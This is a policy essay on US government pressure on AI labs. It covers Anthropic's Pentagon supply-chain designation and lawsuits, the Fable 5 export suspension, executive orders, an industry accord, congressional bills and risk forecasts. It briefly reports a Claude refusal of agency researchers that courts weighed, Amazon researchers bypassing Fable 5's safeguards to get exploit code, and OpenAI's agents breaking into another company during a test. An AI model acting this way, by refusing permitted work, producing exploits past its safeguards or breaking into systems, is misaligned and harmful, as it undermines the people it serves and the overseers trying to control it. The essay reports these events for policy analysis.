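The FASCSA designation does not stop an arms manufacturer from using Claude outside its military work. According to Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Anthropic's products even from military work only after a Pentagon contracting officer instructs it to in writing.

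Hegseth's post went much further than either law. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic the computers that run Claude, and both sell services to the military. If they had obeyed the post as written, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Lin blocked all the other measures on 26 March while the case before her continued. The D.C. Circuit, ruling while the United States was at war with Iran, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

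In August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She reasoned that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. The government's only justification was Michael's four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Pentagon rules required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but the government stopped defending that claim once the company showed that it had no access to installed models.

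She also found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another company.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under FASCSA on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority considered it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that lives might be lost as a result, even if the supplier meant no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as requiring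 malicious intent.

The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Judge Lin had given little weight to what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes, but they differ on why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it was retaliating for public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it made the designation because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that Anthropic's advocacy played no part.

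The appeals court's reasoning could apply to other AI labs. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as worrying that "the model is still unpredictable". All such models are unpredictable, and the government had conceded before Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The ruling therefore gives the Pentagon considerable leverage over any lab that wants to attach conditions to its sales to the Pentagon.

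On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small number to generalise from, and appeals courts grant very few such requests.

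By the start of December 2026, Anthropic had won a partial victory. Judge Lin's injunction protects its right to sell to other agencies and to deal with military contractors, while the FASCSA designation keeps it out of Pentagon work unless the full court or the Pentagon changes it.

### Why officials acted

Thompson's argument depends on officials fearing AI's power, or at least expecting to fear it. The record shows little sign of either. Michael's memo was about Claude failing or refusing in battle. He did not claim in it that Claude could kill on a large scale or that Anthropic could use it to resist the state. Michael, who had made the case for the blacklist, also treated Mythos, the most dangerous model, as a separate issue. In May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos, he called it "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*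 (2026), which draws on his interviews with CNBC.

Hegseth's accusation that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" does resemble Thompson's reasoning. But a government could say the same of a company that sold it trucks and forbade it to drive them in certain countries. Michael's explanation in November could also apply to an ordinary supplier. He said Anthropic was a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Judge Lin's account, so either the terms had changed or he was describing them loosely.

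Dependence on one supplier explains more. The Pentagon needed up to six months to remove Claude, and Freedom Bunker reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. The threat to use the Defense Production Act makes sense only if Claude was hard to replace quickly. Yet Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI's deal came within hours of the ban. Officials could reasonably worry about losing Claude during a war, but they did not depend on Anthropic in the longer run.

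Politics is the easiest motive to find in the officials' own words. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth wrote of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Judge Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act was further evidence of bad faith, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security days before Hegseth called the company a danger. But a supplier can be both important and unreliable, which weakens that inference. Michael's email is stronger evidence, because an official who expected sabotage would be unlikely to keep negotiating to buy more of the product.

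Anthropic's refusal of the contract term seems to have started the dispute, as the D.C. Circuit found. Hegseth made his threat conditional on that term, and Anthropic had kept its restrictions for about two years without trouble before the Pentagon demanded it. But the refusal cannot explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells uniforms to the Army should be unable to buy it. Political anger at a company that had argued with the government in public probably explains the breadth of the punishment much better.

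### How the industry read it

Altman had won the contract, but he said publicly that enforcing the designation against Anthropic would be bad for the industry and the country. While answering questions about his Pentagon deal, he said that AGI might be better as a government project. He also called for a close partnership between governments and AI companies, roughly the arrangement OpenAI had just agreed to.

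Karp warned that AI companies could bring nationalization on themselves by provoking a political backlash over lost jobs and refused military work. That backlash would not depend on AI being unusually dangerous. Palantir earns much of its money from the government and had helped bring Claude into military systems, so Karp had good commercial reasons to want AI labs to cooperate.

Other parts of the industry sided with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a supporting brief in their personal capacities. Trade associations of government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or hearing. The government's most visible outside supporter was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government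 and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

In November, a Trump-aligned think tank went further and raised the danger of AI itself, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). This is close to Thompson's argument and to Sacks's complaint about the nuclear comparison, but it came from outside the government, eight months after the designation.

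### Thompson's prediction after nine months

Thompson published his article after the designation, so he cannot be credited with predicting the events of February and early March. Later events can test his claim that a lab that does not leave decisions about its models to elected leaders should expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive.

So far neither has happened. Anthropic kept its chief executive and was still refusing the Pentagon's terms in November. It listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. It had told Judge Lin that the full set of measures could make it lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 and between half and all of its defence-related business. Her injunction prevented much of that loss, so the company's success doesn't show that the original threat was empty.

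Hegseth's attempt to ban all commercial activity with Anthropic supports Thompson's argument more than the outcome does. The ban might have come close to destroying the company if Amazon, Google and others had obeyed it, and officials announced it without any legal authority. But Thompson's claim that rights last only as long as someone with force upholds them gives too little weight to the courts. In this case a district judge upheld the company's rights, and the government largely complied while it appealed.

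The government also gained very little control over Anthropic. It did not get the final say over the company's training runs, model releases, other customers or access to its weights. It used its power as a buyer to punish the company, which falls well short of soft nationalization.

### What the dispute says about more dangerous AI

The dispute shows that officials may fight hard for control over how the military uses AI even when they merely find it useful. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would stop a lab from training or releasing something dangerous, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on a model, whereas a government that feared mass casualties would want to add them. The dispute also involved only one administration and one company during a war, so it can't establish how governments in general would behave.

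The legal tools have the same limitation. A supply-chain designation can keep a model out of government systems, but it can't stop the company from selling it to everyone else. A lab with no government business could ignore the designation. To control the development of a dangerous model, the government would need a licensing law, some other act of Congress or a much broader reading of its existing powers.

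Courts would probably give officials more leeway if the danger were real and well documented. Judge Lin accepted that a genuine emergency can justify acting before a company gets a hearing, and she ruled against the government partly because it could not point to such an emergency. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon over a model that might refuse an instruction, so it would presumably defer at least as much over one that might help to kill thousands of people, provided that Congress had passed a law covering the case.

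The best evidence of how the government would treat a more dangerous system is its response to Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, five weeks after the designation. The company briefed senior officials before it gave anyone outside the company access, and later shared the model with government partners. On 17 April Amodei had talks at the White House that Judge Lin's order calls "productive and constructive". According to news reports from around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Officials had just blacklisted Anthropic, but they tried to get access to its more capable model and did not try to take the model over. However, Anthropic had offered that access voluntarily, and a lab that withheld such a model might get a very different response.

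## What governments have done and proposed

The US government has mostly asked AI labs to cooperate. Its most forceful step so far came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Members of Congress have proposed going much further, with a ban on superintelligence and a tax that the largest labs would pay in shares. The European Union has a binding AI law, and China screens AI services before the public can use them.

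The first American rule for frontier models, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, required developers to report any training run that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. Its definition of the models it covered mentioned those that could make it much easier for non-experts to design or use CBRN weapons, so weapon-level danger was an explicit reason for the order. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct in the entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. His administration's plan of July 2025 described AI as a global race for military, economic and technological advantage, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan And Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

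### Mythos and the order of 2 June

Officials began to speak differently about advanced AI after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In May, Dan Richard, a senior technology official at the CIA, said agencies holding sensitive information should treat models like Mythos as a "reflection point" (Konkel, 2026, *Advanced AI models bring government to 'reflection point,' CIA official says*). The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned in a brief of the risks from these models' hacking abilities.

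On 2 June Trump signed an executive order in response to these risks. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a review that works like this:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
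3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

Developers can decline to participate, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could guide a beginner through growing a virus would escape review if it was bad at hacking. Other parts of the order create a clearing house for software flaws and aim to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

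An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled hours beforehand. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had called Trump to argue that the 90 days would slow American labs in their competition with China. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

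The episode shows how much influence the companies had, but the loss to public safety is easy to overstate because the 90-day review would also have been voluntary. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, argues that the signed order rests on the same logic as the Biden order Trump abolished, since both let the government see powerful models before the public does. Biden's order, however, required companies to report.

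### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

Ten days after disclaiming compulsory licences, the administration imposed one under a different law.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a few partners could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team alerted the White House.

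At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone worldwide.

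According to Reuters (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic replied the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected that the government had not followed a clear and fair process set by law.

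Anthropic later tested its claim and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the decision they concerned was costing it money. If the results are right, the bypass gave a foreign spy almost nothing new, although officials may reasonably have feared that a worse bypass would follow.

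The government relaxed the order in stages, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls if the company did not keep these commitments.

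This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its legal basis was doubtful. Users of Fable 5 access it remotely and never receive its weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but its order covered foreigners from every country.

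The government's best reply may be that foreigners can train their own models on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because export rules already let companies share finished software with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled user can, with great effort, work out its source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule.

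The decision also did not go through the usual checks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. An earlier letter to the department, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked about interagency review and the factual basis for the risk.

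The Fable 5 order came closer to soft nationalization than anything else the government has done. For 18 days, officials decided who could use the models and which Anthropic employees could work with them. They did not decide what the company could train next, and they gave the control back. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. According to Sobhan, Altman complained that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

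### A public share in the companies

Talk of public ownership began that same month, for reasons unrelated to weapons. On 5 June Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, which he called a partnership with the American people. Buntz also relays a report that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with the companies about buying shares.

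Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on the largest AI companies, which Buntz lists as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. Trump said his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart".

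The two ideas would affect the companies very differently. Half of Anthropic would be worth nearly $1 trillion at its November valuation. If a public fund held half the shares and they carried votes, nobody could outvote it. That would be very close to nationalization in the strict sense. A stake of a few percent, like the 5% Altman has floated, would bring in money but little control, unless it came with special rights.

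Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told his followers that foreigners would not trust an AI company that the American government partly owned, comparing this to Americans' distrust of the Chinese company Huawei. A government worried about mass casualties might accept that distrust, but one that wants American AI to dominate world markets has good reason to avoid it. The accord that the companies signed in September does not give the government a stake in them.

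### The September accord and the task forces

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, commits each of them to four layers of checks. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, and that stop them from breaking into other systems;
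- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and sees that someone fixes the problems.

The accord therefore explicitly covers two of the four CBRN dangers. It also covers AI systems that act without orders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links that wording to the break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed.

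The accord is weak on enforcement. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes there is no common testing method. The accord gives nobody the power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law one day.

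On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is to consult companies, religious organisations, consumer groups and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the force's stated purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The firm thinks the White House had moved from scrutinising models before release, its aim in June, towards letting companies police themselves.

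The Justice Department has its own task force, which it announced on 5 November. According to the National Law Review (2026), the task force's targets include criminal organisations, fraudsters and foreign states that misuse AI. It will also advise on new laws, provided they promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The plan is mainly to prosecute misuse of AI, and includes little on how labs should build it.

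On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on a set of deadlines, according to CNA. By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how its controls will keep models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have held a meeting of its independent board committee. None of the deadlines is for passing an audit, so a company could meet them all with a model that its auditor considers unsafe.

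### What Congress has proposed

Congress has considered binding rules since before Mythos. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to join a federal testing programme if they train a system with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold Biden's order used. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that the bill would also cover those who publish such models for public download.

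In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a lab to slow or shut down a model that the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the means to do this and report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would write into law a power like the one Lutnick improvised in June, and unlike an export control, it would cover a model that only Americans use.

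The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493), which Sanders introduced on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently prohibit systems that MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes as surpassing human intelligence or able to overthrow human government. It would also pause development of less extreme "advanced" AI until Congress passes safety rules.

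*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a proposal for a new cabinet department to oversee AI labs. Labs would need its permits to work on advanced AI and would have to open their data centres and computer systems to the department. The department's head would define "advanced" with a threshold that could change as the technology does. That would give one official the kind of discretion that Dwarkesh Patel fears a future government would abuse.

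The bill's penalties come closest to treating AI as a weapon of mass destruction. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some could not work in the industry for ten. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced closure, or the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. Companies would stay in private hands, but the government would have the final say over their most important training runs, so the bill would take more control from the labs than a large public shareholding might.

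Some proposals only prepare for a crisis. A June amendment published by the House Rules Committee would have the Pentagon run war games on artificial general intelligence and plan how to coordinate with AI developers and data-centre companies in an emergency.

### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. Bills from the old Congress expire then, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic leaders want to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has asked for a pause and a ban on superintelligence on the new Congress's first day. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no agreement among members on the main ideas, including whether federal rules should replace state rules and whether the Senate needs a new AI committee.

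Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. A ban on superintelligence or a 50% tax therefore has very little chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless a disaster changes Republicans' minds.

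Rules on incident reports, outside evaluations and a shutdown power have a better chance of becoming law. Lieu and Moran's bill already has a sponsor from each party, and the accord concedes that its audits might belong in law. Congress could also attach such rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to block. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to match their proposals to the framework the White House published in March. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices, respect copyright, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. None of these goals concerns mass casualties, so a law that satisfied both parties might not address the risk of AI causing them.

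### Europe and China

The European Union already has a legal power that the US Congress is still debating. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble names lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one such risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which requires them to assess that danger along with cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

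A developer does not need permission to release a model in Europe. But since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. This combination of mandatory testing and a power of recall goes well beyond Trump's order but falls short of the permits in the Sanders bill. The Commission's authority covers only the European market, so it can't stop a company from training a model in the United States, and the AI Act does not apply to military uses.

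European customers lost access to Fable 5 when an order from Washington led to its suspension. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". They argued that Europe needs its own AI, which would mean more labs to control.

China's government has more ways to direct companies, so it could probably get an AI lab's cooperation without taking it over. Rules from 2023, which mainly concern political content, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. State bodies also hold 1% "golden shares" in units of ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's main AI developers, and a 2017 law requires every organisation to assist state intelligence work.

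Official Chinese guidance from 2024 mentions that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of many of their strongest models, which anyone can copy, including foreign governments. The Chinese government would be unlikely to allow this if it regarded the weights as weapons. Its strong control of AI thus came from concern about speech and industrial policy, not from fear of mass destruction.

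### What prompted each measure

| Measure | Step on the scale | Main reason given | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 (revoked) | Compulsory reporting | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other risks | Warnings |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Testing, with power to withdraw a model | Health, safety and rights, including CBRN risk | Warnings and the spread of chatbots |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary testing | Cyberattacks, and keeping the American lead | Demonstrated ability (Mythos) |
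| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Licensing, in effect a short ban | Use by foreign military intelligence | A reported flaw in safeguards |
| Talk of public stakes, June 2026 | Shareholding | Sharing wealth | Rising company values |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Power to order a shutdown | Dangerous models | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Permits and prohibition | Loss of human control | Warnings, and that summer's incidents |
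| Accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | Safety and public trust | Incidents and warnings |

The last column gives the order of events, which can't prove causation. Biden and the EU acted on warnings alone, before any model had shown that it could attack a whole network. But the Trump administration heard the same warnings for more than a year and still cut regulation. It later changed course, and the timing supports Amrith Ramkumar's view that Mythos was the cause. Anthropic says it worked with officials on the approach behind the June order for ten weeks before 30 June, which would mean the work began about two weeks after it announced Mythos.

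Incidents seem to have affected the administration less than one might expect. Amazon's report of a modest flaw that is not known to have hurt anyone led to the toughest order within days. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, the White House eventually responded with a voluntary accord. One likely reason is that officials feared who might use the models. Foreign spies might have used Fable 5, and the government could already use export controls against them. It had no such tool for an American company whose own agents had misbehaved during a test.

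Rivalry with China stopped the 90-day review, which would have applied to American labs, but it also justified an abrupt ban on foreign users. A lab that expects this government to step in should worry more about a model that helps China than about one that endangers Americans in other ways.

### Why the administration chose voluntary measures

Disbelief is not a good explanation, at least for some senior officials. On 30 June CIA Director John Ratcliffe said at an Amazon conference that he had discussed frontier models with many of the president's advisers, and that it would not be misplaced to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). In the same speech he said that the CIA can't wait for a risk-free approach and has to move fast. He was speaking to companies whose products his agency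 wants to buy, so the phrase may have been partly a compliment. But someone can believe the comparison and conclude that his own side needs the weapon first.

The American government reached the same conclusion in the 1940s, when it built the bomb itself. In 2026 it doesn't have to build the models, because private companies are already doing so at their own expense and mostly sharing them with officials. Voluntary review gives the NSA an early look at new models without a takeover or a fight in Congress. The companies' influence also mattered, as the calls before the cancelled signing show, and AP reports that Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market.

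Labs are also under pressure to comply with the voluntary measures. Lutnick can bring back the controls on Anthropic's models, and every other lab has seen how quickly he imposed them. The June order lets a company refuse to give the government an early look at its next model, but refusing would be a serious commercial risk. This threat is weaker than a law because a court might strike down the next letter imposing controls, and because the threat depends on who is in office.

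The administration has done some of what Rob Wiblin said a frightened government would do when he listed the steps nine months ago. It now deals with the whole industry and is trying to keep the most capable models from China. But it has not asked Congress for a power to stop careless developers, and its June order barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers from their work. Officials act as though they take the danger of AI-assisted hacking seriously, but they have taken no comparable step on biological weapons, which could kill far more people.

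## Forecasts and opinion surveys

Experts in recent surveys put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at about 0.3%. Most forecasts put the chance that the US government will take control of an AI company or project by the end of the decade between 20% and 40%, but it is less clear what would count as control. Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the question.

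### Expert estimates of biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 general forecasters with strong records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports that the median expert answered 0.3%.

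The participants also considered 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, but fell to 0.4% with both safeguards in place. The first required frontier models to have private weights and resist attempts to bypass their refusals, and the second was a law in major economies requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

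If the experts are right, these two rules would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added, and companies could follow them while remaining privately owned. But US law requires neither, and the first would stop developers from publishing the most capable open models.

The virology scenario had already come true by April 2025 with OpenAI's o3 model, though most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk had risen fivefold. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people later that year, the median estimate was again 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Different people answered the two surveys, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that people may raise their estimates less when a worrying result occurs than when they imagine it.

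Three months later, after learning that AI had not clearly helped beginners in the Active Site trial, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, which brought the median down to 0.2%. The 15 who had predicted the trial best started with a lower median, 0.18%, which fell to 0.10%. Forecasters put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial were to find that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group.

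The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The question also covered laboratory accidents, so forecasters who gave high answers were not necessarily expecting an attack.

Experts and general forecasters have also disagreed with each other about longer periods and worse disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives results from a 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT came out, in which participants estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within five years.

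| Deadline | Superforecasters (median) | Experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |

Nobody will be able to check such estimates soon, because even a decade without an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be only weak evidence for a lower estimate over a higher one. The chance of such a decade is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year, and 86% if it is 1.5% a year.

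Researchers can score forecasts on shorter-term questions. Forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test but overestimated it in the Active Site trial. Someone who reacted to the first error by assuming that everything will happen sooner than experts expect would have done badly on the second.

All these estimates concern biology. Estimates for AI that escapes human control often come from individuals. For example, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. He knows the technology well, but his estimate doesn't show how many experts agree.

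### Forecasts of state control

There are few public forecasts of state control. The most careful one is in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which describes a workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran in 2025 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy took part.

Forecasters assumed that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States would build an AI system that makes leading AI research teams ten times faster. They then estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first such system. A project counted only if the government decided when training started and stopped and obtained the finished model.

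The average answer was 34%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants also gave a range for their own uncertainty, which on average ran from 11% to 61%. They divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

- a consortium of several labs under government leadership (14%);
- a single company under a voluntary contract (9%);
- a government laboratory (4%);
- nationalization of a private lab's project partway through (4%);
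- legal compulsion of a single company (3%).

The 4% for nationalization covers only a state takeover of a lab during the final project. An earlier takeover would count as a government laboratory, and one after the system was finished would not count at all, although two participants thought a late takeover more likely because officials would by then have seen what the system could do. The definition also excluded regulation, so even a president with the power to stop any training run would not meet it if the company alone kept the finished model. On these participants' assumptions, the chance of some binding government control is therefore at least 34%, and probably a good deal higher.

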